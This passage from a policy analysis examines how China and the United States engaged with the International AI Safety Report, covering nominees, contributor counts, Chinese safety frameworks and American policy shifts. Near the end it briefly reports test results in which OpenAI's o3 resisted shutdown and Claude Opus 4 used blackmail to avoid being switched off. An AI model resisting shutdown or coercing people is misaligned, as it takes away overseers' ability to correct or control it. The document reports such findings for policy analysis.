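The disadvantage is that governments have little stake in the result. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council revise the wording of the United Nations AI panel's reports to encourage political buy-in. Each amendment would need a two-thirds majority, as would the final report if the council could not reach consensus. Every country could therefore try to change a sentence, but none could block one alone. The International AI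 Safety Report gives governments no way to block or amend its wording, so an official in Beijing who dislikes a finding can ignore it without contradicting anything China has agreed to.

### Yi Zeng, China's nominee

Yi Zeng represented China in both 2024 and 2025. The interim and 2025 editions list Zeng as a member from the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation. Zeng was still China's nominee on the government's July 2025 list of Bengio's panel. The 2026 edition names only the countries and refers readers to its website for the members.

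Zeng researches brain-inspired AI and the ethics, safety and governance of AI. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile for a conference in Singapore, describes him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). He also founded and directs a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment", the problem of ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as they intend.

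Zeng advises the government but holds no government office. According to SCAI, he is a board member of China's national governance committee for "next generation" AI. GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, places that committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists a seat on an AI ethics sub-committee and expert roles at the UN, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. These posts give him a way to reach officials, but they are not evidence that any ministry told him what to write about the drafts.

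Zeng changed employers in 2026. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) still described him as a researcher at the Academy. The Chinese news site Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reported that by July he held a chair at Renmin University in Beijing and remained dean of Beijing-AISI. Its headline was his warning at the World Peace Forum in Beijing that there has always been a risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction, and he added that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. On this subject Zeng sounds much closer to Bengio than to the many researchers who consider such fears exaggerated. His support for a passage on loss of control is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials would support it too.

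Many other governments nominated officials. The July 2025 list named nominees for 28 of its 30 countries. Judging by job titles, 15 of the 28 worked in a ministry, another government office or a state agency, not counting research posts at public institutes.

| Type of nominee, July 2025 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry, government office or state agency | 15 | Britain's chief scientific adviser for technology; a French national coordinator for AI; a director general in the Turkish industry ministry |
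| University, research body, company or other organisation | 13 | Zeng for China; a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras; the chief technology officer of Sony Group for Japan |

The list gives the South Korean nominee the same title as the Nigerian nominee, adviser to the "Honourable Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy". This looks like a copying error, since both earlier editions describe him as a professor at Seoul National University, and the table counts him as an academic.

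The United States chose officials from the Commerce Department. Saif Khan served for the first two editions, and by July 2025 Abby Warren, the department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology, had replaced him. A lawyer in that post can bring the department's objections to the panel and report back the next day. Zeng could object as a scientist who knew the field, and might or might not pass the discussion on to a ministry. The roles were roughly reversed in 1958, when the Soviet Union had a senior diplomat in the conference room and the United States did not.

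A researcher can still be a sensible choice for a panel that gives only technical feedback. Australia also chose one for the Report's 2026 edition, Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, CSIRO. But if Chinese officials wanted the Report to reflect their own position, they could have sent an official, as the Americans did.

### Counting the China-based contributors

The count below includes everyone an edition lists at an organisation in mainland China, whatever their nationality. It excludes people of Chinese origin who work elsewhere. People at Hong Kong organisations are counted separately. Companies and civil society groups that reviewed drafts are also counted separately, because the editions name the organisations but not the individual reviewers.

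| Role | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, lead writers, chapter leads, scientific lead and the Chair's own advisers | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 |
| Other writers | 1 of 28 (Kwan Yee Ng) | 1 of 28 (Kwan Yee Ng) |
| Senior advisers | 2 of 32 (Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang) | 2 of 24 (Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang) |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 1 of 33 (Yi Zeng) | 1 of 32 (China's nominee) |
| **People in total** | **4 of 96** | **4 of 92** |
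| Companies that reviewed drafts | 1 of 14 (Zhipu.ai) | 0 of 18 |
| Civil society groups that reviewed drafts | 0 of 19 | 0 of 30 |

The 2025 total matches Bengio's figure of 96 experts. The 2026 edition gives a figure of over 100, which must include some people outside these roles, perhaps reviewers. It also thanks several dozen informal reviewers, who are not in the count, without giving their employers. One of the civil society reviewers in 2026 was AI Safety Asia, which the table lists as a regional group.

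Ng works for Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organisation. Bengio separately thanked Concordia AI for its comments on the 2025 edition. Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology was a writer for that edition, and Pascale Fung, who had worked at the same university, was a senior adviser until she joined Meta. The 2026 edition lists no writers or advisers from Hong Kong institutions. The number of contributors with links to China, including Hong Kong, therefore fell from six to four.

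Yao, who like Bengio has won the Turing Award, and Zhang are both at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Neither represents the Chinese government on the Report, because the Chair appoints the senior advisers. Bengio already knew both men through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the three started with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and fellow senior adviser, in October 2023, a month before the Bletchley summit. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports on the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026. The participants signed a statement warning that groups with limited technical skills might acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

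This long cooperation probably makes it easier for Yao and Zhang to criticise a draft frankly. It also means Bengio recruited his Chinese advisers from people who already shared his concerns. A Chinese scientist who thinks talk of losing control of AI distracts from ordinary harms, or serves to slow China down, would have had no obvious way to join the group.

Only about 4 per cent of the contributors are based in China, although the 2026 edition reports that the country produced 24.2 per cent of the "notable" AI models of 2024. Part of the difference follows from the rules, which allow each country one nominee whatever the size of its AI industry. No such limit applies to the writers, whom Bengio appoints with the secretariat's advice. China had a nominee on the panel in 2026, but only one of the 33 writers worked for a Chinese organisation. Nine were at American universities, so researchers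 based in the United States wrote a good part of the text even though the country had no nominee.

Few of the people Bengio and the secretariat could ask directly during drafting worked in China, but this does not prove that Chinese views had little effect. One well-supported comment from Zeng could have changed a whole section, while another contributor might have sent pages of comments that the writers rejected. Ng could have written much of the material on China or none of it. Writers outside China may also know the subject well. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, studies Chinese AI policy.

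### A British and Canadian office

No Chinese organisation has a place in the secretariat. In 2026 nine of its members worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The secretariat's work is administrative, but some of it affects the text. It collates the panel's comments, and it also advises Bengio on whom to recruit and how to make the Report suitable for policymakers. A Chinese reader inclined to distrust the Report could point out that the UK and Canada are both close allies of the United States.

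The British Crown owns the text. The interim edition was Crown copyright, and both full editions are marked "Crown owned" but carry a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt most of the material. A Chinese ministry could translate and publish a whole edition without British permission. Crown ownership is therefore mainly a symbolic obstacle, although the symbolism might matter to a government that wants a neutral document.

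### Chinese models, pledges and rules in the text

Chinese technology is much more visible in the Report than Chinese contributors are. In January 2025, Bengio's late note about o3 also cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that month, as evidence that researchers were lowering the cost of such systems. A year later, five of the twelve language systems Bengio and colleagues listed as examples of general-purpose AI were Chinese: DeepSeek-V3.2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They also listed an image generator from Alibaba and, among the agents, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5.

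None of these Chinese companies reviewed the 2026 draft, although Zhipu had reviewed the previous edition. Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, LG and OpenAI, which developed five of the seven other language systems, did review it. This gave them a chance to correct mistakes about their own models and point out evidence in their favour. The lists name only the organisations that took part, so they don't show whether the secretariat invited Chinese companies that declined.

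Bengio and colleagues cover Chinese safety practices in less detail. Their section on managing risks has one sentence on the pledges of 17 Chinese AI companies, which an industry alliance released in December 2024 and updated in 2025, and it does not describe what the companies promised. By contrast, a table of several pages covers the safety frameworks of 12 developers, listing the risks each framework addresses and the measures each developer would take if a model became too dangerous. Nine of these developers are American, and the others are Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

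The imbalance is partly due to the table's scope, which is limited to developers that signed a set of voluntary commitments connected with the Seoul summit and then published a framework. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed, but by November 2025 none of them had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Five signatories from other countries had not done so either. The writers could still have told readers more about the 17 companies' pledges, which are the nearest Chinese equivalent.

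Chinese government policy gets somewhat more attention. The Report refers several times to the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and suggests countermeasures from development to deployment. It lists the Framework among the main new instruments of 2025, alongside a European Union code of practice and a G7 reporting scheme, and names China first among jurisdictions that have begun to require or encourage better evidence about AI risks. The Report thus presents Chinese policy as part of normal international practice, which should make it easier for officials in Beijing to cite at home. But its descriptions are too short to show an American official how a Chinese regulator would judge a dangerous model.

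### An assessment led from China

Zeng has helped set up another international assessment. In March 2026, a month after the second edition came out, he chaired a meeting at which more than 50 experts discussed plans for a report on the risks and governance of the most advanced AI. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-run organisation whose AI committee Zeng co-chairs, hosted the meeting.

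The result, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), appeared in November as part of a planned annual series. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, it makes recommendations, including joint safety evaluations and shared incident reporting. It also uses 22 indicators to assess how well prepared 24 countries are, and finds that most are stronger on institutions than on technical testing. It describes crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing dangers, and the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as still poorly understood.

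More than a dozen Chinese companies took part in the Chinese-led assessment, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, so Chinese developers are willing to contribute to this kind of work at least when a Chinese organisation runs it. Some foreign researchers have worked on both that assessment and the International AI Safety Report. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a French non-profit, led a chapter of the Report's 2026 edition and contributed to the Chinese assessment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge informally reviewed the 2026 edition and led the Chinese assessment with Zeng and Qiao Qian.

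## 2025 and 2026: how Beijing received the Report

The clearest Chinese references to the Report in 2025 and 2026 came from a retired diplomat, a state newspaper and a university. A citation by a serving official or in an official document would be stronger evidence that Chinese officials used the Report. Former officials and government advisers carry less authority, and articles in state media and university studies mainly show that educated Chinese readers could learn about it. Chinese scientists advised on the Report, but their involvement does not show that officials used it.

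### Speeches and plans by serving officials

Senior Chinese officials often spoke about AI risk in early 2025. On 21 January Ding Xuexiang, an executive vice premier and one of the country's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence, and wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. Ding spoke eight days before the first full edition of the Report appeared, so he could have drawn only on the interim edition.

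Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing had a better opportunity to mention the Report when he attended the Paris summit in February as President Xi Jinping's special representative, because Bengio had published it for the summit about two weeks earlier. Zhang referred instead to the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's October 2023 statement of principles. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* summarises both speeches without mentioning the Report.

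That omission is some evidence that the Report was not cited, because Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the Report's writers and her colleagues would probably have noticed a citation. But a summary can leave out a citation, and officials often read papers that they never name in public. The same caution applies to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang said there that humanity should always control AI, but the government did not publish his full remarks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* also covers speeches by the science minister, a vice foreign minister and an official from the state planning commission. None of them cites the Report in that account, although Bengio gave a keynote at the same conference.

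Officials also took two steps at home soon after the first full edition came out, but Concordia AI traces both to a Communist Party resolution of July 2024, which had already linked AI safety to national security. On 25 February 2025 the government released a new national emergency plan that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session that treated AI risk as a matter of public security. The emergency plan replaced one from 2005, and officials seem unlikely to have added AI to it in the four weeks after the Report came out.

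### Fu Ying in Paris

The best-known Chinese comment on the Report came from Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to Britain who now works at Tsinghua University. She spoke on a panel with Bengio in Paris around the opening of the summit, and two accounts of her remarks give quite different impressions.

According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu Ying poked fun at the Report in front of Bengio. She thanked him for the "very, very long" document and said that the Chinese translation ran to around 400 pages and that she had not finished it. The joke does not appear in *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an account from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at her own university. In that account, she said that the Report had "received much attention in China" and singled out as thought-provoking a passage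 on how the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes.

Both accounts can be accurate, since people often tease an author while praising the book. The BBC was supporting a headline about a clash, and Tsinghua had little reason to record that its speaker had not finished reading the Report. Tsinghua based its text on her remarks and did not present it as a transcript.

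The translation may be better evidence of Chinese interest than the compliment. The British government translated only the executive summary into Chinese. If a 400-page Chinese version existed by the summit, somebody had translated the whole edition in under two weeks, perhaps by machine. Neither account identifies the translator. Fu Ying also did not say whether the "much attention" came from scientists, think tanks or ministries.

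A retired diplomat of her seniority probably knows what her former colleagues consider acceptable, so her praise suggests that people could praise the Report publicly without offending Beijing. It does not show that any ministry had read the Report or asked her to mention it. She was also being polite to a fellow panellist, and she was not a typical member of the Chinese foreign policy establishment. In July 2025 she signed a statement with Bengio, Andrew Yao and others warning that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control.

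The two seriously disagreed about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Fu Ying argued that openness gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, although he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in the Chinese system DeepSeek than in ChatGPT. The Chinese government could not simply accept the Report's concerns about open models, because China's leading developers had staked much of their success on them.

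Some advisers had more direct access to the leadership than Fu Ying. Zheng Nanning, a former university president, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, though the contents of the briefing are not public. According to Concordia AI, he warned at the Shanghai conference that July that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Bengio has given similar warnings, but Zheng is an established scientist who could have reached this view from the research itself.

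### Risk categories in the AI Safety Governance Framework

On 15 September 2025 two Chinese bodies released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, the Chinese official document that most resembles the Report. The bodies were TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet and AI. Alibaba, Huawei and leading universities contributed to the framework.

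*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Framework as non-binding guidance, mostly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. But it can quickly lead to binding rules. TC260 released version 1.0 in September 2024 and by January 2025 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by autumn 2025.

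Version 2.0 moved closer to the Report's concerns. It warns that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to exclude such material from training data. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, and the document suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It also says that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Bengio took the same side when this was argued in Paris seven months earlier.

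Such a resemblance has three possible explanations. The drafters may have cited the Report by name, borrowed its wording or structure without naming it, or reached the same conclusions independently after watching the same events and reading the same studies.

The risk categories are a good place to look for borrowing, because the same harms can be sorted in many ways. Like the Report, the Framework has three categories, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, application risks from its use, and derivative risks are its wider effects on society and the environment. The Framework's column below also uses examples from *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs.

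| Harm | Category in the Report | Category in the Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scams that use deepfakes | Malicious use | Application |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Malicious use | Application |
| Discrimination caused by biased training data | Malfunction | Inherent |
| AI beyond human control | Malfunction | Derivative |
| Job losses | Systemic | Derivative |

The match is only partial. The Report sorts harms largely by whether anyone intended them, while the Framework sorts them by how far removed they are from the technology itself. The Framework's application risks therefore include both intended harms, such as scams, and unintended ones, such as faulty chips. The most revealing difference is loss of control, which the Report treats as a malfunction. Geopolitechs lists AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control among the Framework's derivative risks, next to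 unemployment and the electricity use of data centres. If the drafters had been copying the Report's categories, they would have had little reason to move it there.

The timing of the third category is harder to interpret. Geopolitechs says version 1.0 already had all three categories. But DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), written when version 1.0 came out, lists only inherent and application risks, and SESEC agrees. If they are right, TC260 added a category much like "systemic risks" within eight months of the Report's first full edition. The timing would fit borrowing, but the subject matter was not new. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage from version 1.0 about AI transforming views on "employment, fertility, and education". The drafters probably gave a separate heading to concerns they already had, and Geopolitechs probably applied the newer headings to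 the older text.

The official announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, links the Framework to China's Global AI Governance Initiative and does not mention the Report. An expert quoted by China Daily said that the drafters were aligning with international norms and responding to ideas such as "trustworthy AI". That phrase was common in Europe years before the Report existed, so its use is not evidence of the Report's influence.

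Independent agreement therefore explains most of the resemblance at least as well as borrowing does. Chinese companies had released many powerful open models during 2025, which gave regulators their own reasons to worry about misuse. Some of the Framework's drafters may well have read the Report, but the Framework's categories are not evidence that they did. The Report's 2026 edition does cite the Framework.

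Chinese experts who accept that a risk exists may still give it a low priority. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technical maturity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. The International AI Safety Report does not rank risks, so CAICT was not contradicting it. But an American official could not have learned CAICT's priorities from a shared list of risks.

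### A claim about Chinese law

In July 2026 participants in a dialogue organised by Brookings, an American think tank, remarked that the Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk "appear in Chinese AI law" and are driving work to track those risks, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If this were right, China would be using the Report's structure in its own rules, which goes well beyond nominating an adviser.

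The remark is hard to check because the dialogue's rules keep speakers anonymous and the summary does not name a law. For California, though, the summary names SB 53, which includes rules on reporting AI incidents.

China had no comprehensive AI law in 2025, so the speaker could not have been referring to one. That March the standing committee of its legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on such a law. At the end of the year Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, still described the system as a fragmented mixture of principles, rules for particular sectors and low-level regulations. Sheehan and Singer found that the main motive for the binding rules had been to control politically sensitive content, while privacy, discrimination and effects on workers were secondary. Rules written mainly to control such content are unlikely to contain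 the Report's categories.

The speaker may have been using "law" loosely for the Framework. But the Framework is not binding, and its categories are different.

A closer match is CAICT's tests, published in November 2025, of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The tests are part of a programme that tracks risks, and Concordia AI's English summary says they covered "malfunction risks", such as faulty code, and "misuse risks", such as writing malware, which are two of the Report's three categories. However, Concordia AI may have chosen the English terms itself, and tests by a think tank are not law either. Without the name of a statute or regulation, the Brookings remark is best treated as a lead to follow up.

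### Chinese institutions and the United Nations

China also created its own bodies and plans in 2025. The people who created them often worked with Bengio and his colleagues but seldom used the Report itself.

At the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions announced the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Fu Ying said China had chosen a network over a single institute so that everyone could take part. The association's founding members include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and the Institute of Automation, where Yi Zeng then worked. Yao, a senior adviser to the Report, gave the keynote at the launch.

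In July 2025 Huo Fupeng of the state planning commission became the first official to confirm publicly that the association's founders had acted "with the support of the government". He was speaking at the association's session of the Shanghai conference, where Bengio also took part. The association released a new version of the safety pledges that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024, which five more companies had signed by then. The new version added promises to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to join international discussions of AI safety. It did not define the frontier risks, although the Report could have provided a ready-made list.

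The conference organisers also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including mutually recognised safety tests, a system for sharing information about threats, and emergency responses. Governments would need to agree on technical facts in these areas. For the science, the organisers looked to the United Nations and urged it to set up its planned scientific panel soon. Concordia AI's summary of the plan mentions no role for the Report. The plan's status was also unclear, because the organisers issued it under the conference's name and did not say which ministries would carry it out.

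The most surprising omission of the Report was in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues published at the World Internet Conference that November. The paper was the predecessor of the Chinese-led assessment of 2026, and Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped lead both. Its survey of international efforts has 60 footnotes and covers the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, the UN's scientific panel, the scientists' dialogues in which Bengio and Yao take part, and even the safety policies of individual American companies, but it does not include the Report.

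Zeng had advised on the Report, so he knew about it. The survey deals mostly with policies and institutions rather than scientific assessments, which may be why it omits the Report. But it does include two reports by a UN advisory body and one on military AI. Zeng, Wang and colleagues also recommend the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the Report's inspirations, as a blueprint for assessing AI risks scientifically.

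A preference for the UN is the more likely explanation. Zeng, Wang and colleagues proposed a UN-centred system in which countries would jointly test advanced models, publish the results and warn one another of new dangers. According to Concordia AI, they also wanted emergency procedures to suspend dangerous experiments and halt model releases. They objected that only a small group of countries took part in existing cross-border tests. A British-run assessment was an awkward basis for such a system, even though governments outside the West nominate experts to it.

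The Cyberspace Administration organises the World Internet Conference, so these proposals had a good chance of reaching the regulator behind the Framework. But the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI, and Concordia AI concludes that experts, more than political leaders, were driving the discussion of extreme risks.

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a study of AI safety governance from January 2026, also does not mention the Report, and in this case the full text is available to check. The study covers a wide range of other international work, including the UN panel, the OECD's common format for reporting AI incidents, and the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that more than 100 scientists worked on. It names Bengio, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who all work on the Report, as participants in a scientists' dialogue in Venice.

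Bengio's name was therefore acceptable in a publication from a government think tank. The Venice dialogue produced a short joint statement with prominent Chinese signatories, which a Chinese institution can more easily present as partly its own. CAICT was also writing for companies that wanted practical measures, so a long review without recommendations would have been less useful.

CAICT's researchers could also go directly to the kind of studies that the Report summarises. They cite an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs to avoid being switched off. Chinese and American officials could thus start from the same evidence without opening the Report, but they would be less likely to share an account of how strong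 that evidence was. Bengio and the writers try to provide that account.

### The 2026 edition in China

China Daily, a state-run newspaper, covered the second full edition on 14 February 2026, eleven days after it came out. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) reports on a seminar in Washington and is respectful throughout. Xu highlighted the passages about China: its share of notable AI models, the progress of DeepSeek and other open models, the safety pledges and Framework 2.0.

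Xu's article also made the Report look more official than it is, describing more than 100 experts "nominated or supported by" over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Only the advisory panel, about a third of the listed contributors, consists of nominees. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that Beijing had approved much more of the work than it had.

However, the coverage was not simply patriotic. Xu quoted the Report's warning that nobody can recall an open model after its release, which applies to the Chinese models that the article praises. Xu also did not mention that the United States had declined to back this edition, which a state newspaper could have led with if it wanted to use the Report against Washington.

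Later that month, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) introduced the edition to readers of the messaging app WeChat. Liu and Yuan, who were research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai, asked whether the world had become safer since the previous edition. Given their positions, the commentary is evidence that Chinese academics were reading the Report, but not that officials were.

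A longer Fudan study of trends in global AI governance, *全球人工智能治理趋势*, followed in July for a forum at that year's Shanghai conference. In it, 姚, 江 and colleagues (2026) call the January 2025 edition a landmark of cooperation among scientists at a time when governments were giving safety less priority. They also cite the 2026 edition's findings that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about 30 minutes, with an 80 per cent success rate, and that the length of such tasks was doubling every seven months. Like Bengio and the writers, they conclude that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage.

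This is the clearest Chinese use of the Report's findings among these publications. The Fudan scholars also argue that shared tests, risk frameworks and incident-reporting systems can narrow the differences in how countries see the risks and give governments a less politically sensitive place to begin cooperating. But when they discuss which institutions should have authority, they favour the UN as the main channel and describe its new panel as the body that will supply independent scientific assessments.

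In these accounts, serving Chinese officials said no more about the 2026 edition than about the 2025 one. Xu quoted Bengio and two speakers at the Washington seminar, but nobody from the Chinese government. Tanner and colleagues describe how Chinese officials used the July 2026 conference to present China as a partner that helps other countries build their own AI, but do not report any of them citing the Report. Some Brookings participants that month thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously only once they saw evidence of human-level AI, while others thought American actions and the latest models had already begun to change their minds.

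## 2025 and 2026: how Washington moved from backing the Report to declining

The United States backed the first full edition of the Report, published on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump began his second term. It was the only one of the Report's supporters that declined to back the second edition a year later. Washington did not publicly explain why, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from what American officials said and did about AI safety between the two editions.

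### Biden's backing and a new nominee

The American backing in the 2025 edition came from Joe Biden's administration. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department was already the American nominee when the British government first announced the panel, as TechRound, a British news site, reported at the time. Work on the edition finished on 5 December 2024, more than six weeks before Biden left office.

Khan was a senior nominee. IFP's *Saif Khan*, a profile by his current employer, describes him as the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy. He had also worked on semiconductor policy at the White House and advised the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Biden's officials evidently saw no contradiction between competing with China over chips and having Khan advise on the same drafts as a Chinese nominee.

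The new administration had nine days between Trump's inauguration on 20 January and the Report's publication to take the American name off it. Bengio's late note mentions DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out on inauguration day, so someone was still editing the Report after that. But Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not take office until late February, and the new officials may not have known that the Report existed. Their failure to object is not evidence that they approved of it.

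The events of the following months are better evidence. The UK government's drafting rules called for a review of the panel's membership after each summit, and the Paris summit took place in February. By July, Abby Warren, also of the Commerce Department, had replaced Khan on the list of Bengio's panel. Australia and the Philippines had empty seats at the time, so the United States could have left its own empty too. Trump's Commerce Department probably made the new nomination, which would mean it was still willing to advise on the Report five months into the new term.

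### Vance in Paris

In public, the administration sounded much less interested. Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 but did not mention the Report, which Bengio had published for that meeting thirteen days earlier. Vance told the other leaders that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, and that AI safety was the title of a conference "a couple of years ago", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

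Vance's best-known line was that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also suspected the motives of large companies that ask for safety rules, because such rules may protect them from smaller competitors.

Neither argument contradicts the Report, which does not recommend regulation. Vance stressed the risk of acting too early, which is one half of the Report's "evidence dilemma", and left out the risk of waiting.

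Vance came closer to contradicting the Report when he spoke about jobs. He said that AI "will never replace human beings" and would make workers more productive, while the Report treats job losses as a serious possibility on which economists disagree. His position on security was closer to the Report's. He accused authoritarian governments of using stolen AI for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to stop adversaries from obtaining AI capabilities that threaten the public. The Report lists several of the same dangers under malicious use.

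Vance also warned other countries that partnerships with authoritarian regimes never pay off. His examples were subsidised exports such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, not scientific reviews. But an American official who heard the speech would have had little reason to tell the White House about a document on which China also had an adviser.

The summit ended with a statement calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that the signatories included China, France and India, but not the United States or Britain. The statement also supported a "global dialogue" on governance and warned against market concentration. It did not mention the Report, although it endorsed the plan for a scientific panel at the United Nations.

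The American refusal to sign the Paris statement was not an early rejection of the Report, since Britain, which commissions the Report and runs much of its secretariat, also refused. British officials complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security. The American objections were mostly about regulation.

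### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that Biden's administration created to test advanced models, had the most obvious use for the Report of any part of the American government. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The headline of the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

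Lutnick said that people had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he kept the testing. CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives, reports that CAISI would be industry's main contact for testing and research, and would look for vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems.

The more important change was to the risks CAISI would focus on. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and also study foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

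The three risks Lutnick named are all in the Report, so the two bodies were still working on much of the same science. But "demonstrable" is a higher standard than the Report applies. The Report includes dangers for which the evidence is incomplete and tries to describe how incomplete it is. Loss of control is the main example. A tester who waits for a demonstration of it may get one only after a system has escaped control, although experiments on deception or resistance to shutdown can provide earlier evidence. Lutnick's list begins with "such as", so it did not forbid CAISI from studying loss of control, but it did not encourage the staff to do so either.

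### The AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The order called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July. At the front of the document, Trump describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. The Plan's first two footnotes cite the January order and Vance's Paris speech, but the Plan does not cite the Report.

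The Plan does agree with the Report on some technical points. Both say that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and the Plan asks for research on the problem. The Plan also warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. As with China's AI Safety Governance Framework, this agreement is hard to interpret because it may be independent. These points could have come from the Report, but they could as easily have come from American laboratories.

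Two headings in the White House's online summary of its *AI Action Plan* bear on the later decision. One is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The Plan complains that many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for surveillance technology. It names the United Nations, the OECD and the G7, among others, but does not mention the Report.

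The other heading calls for the American government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models, a job that went to CAISI. A government with this aim has less need for a foreign summary and may also see one as a rival authority.

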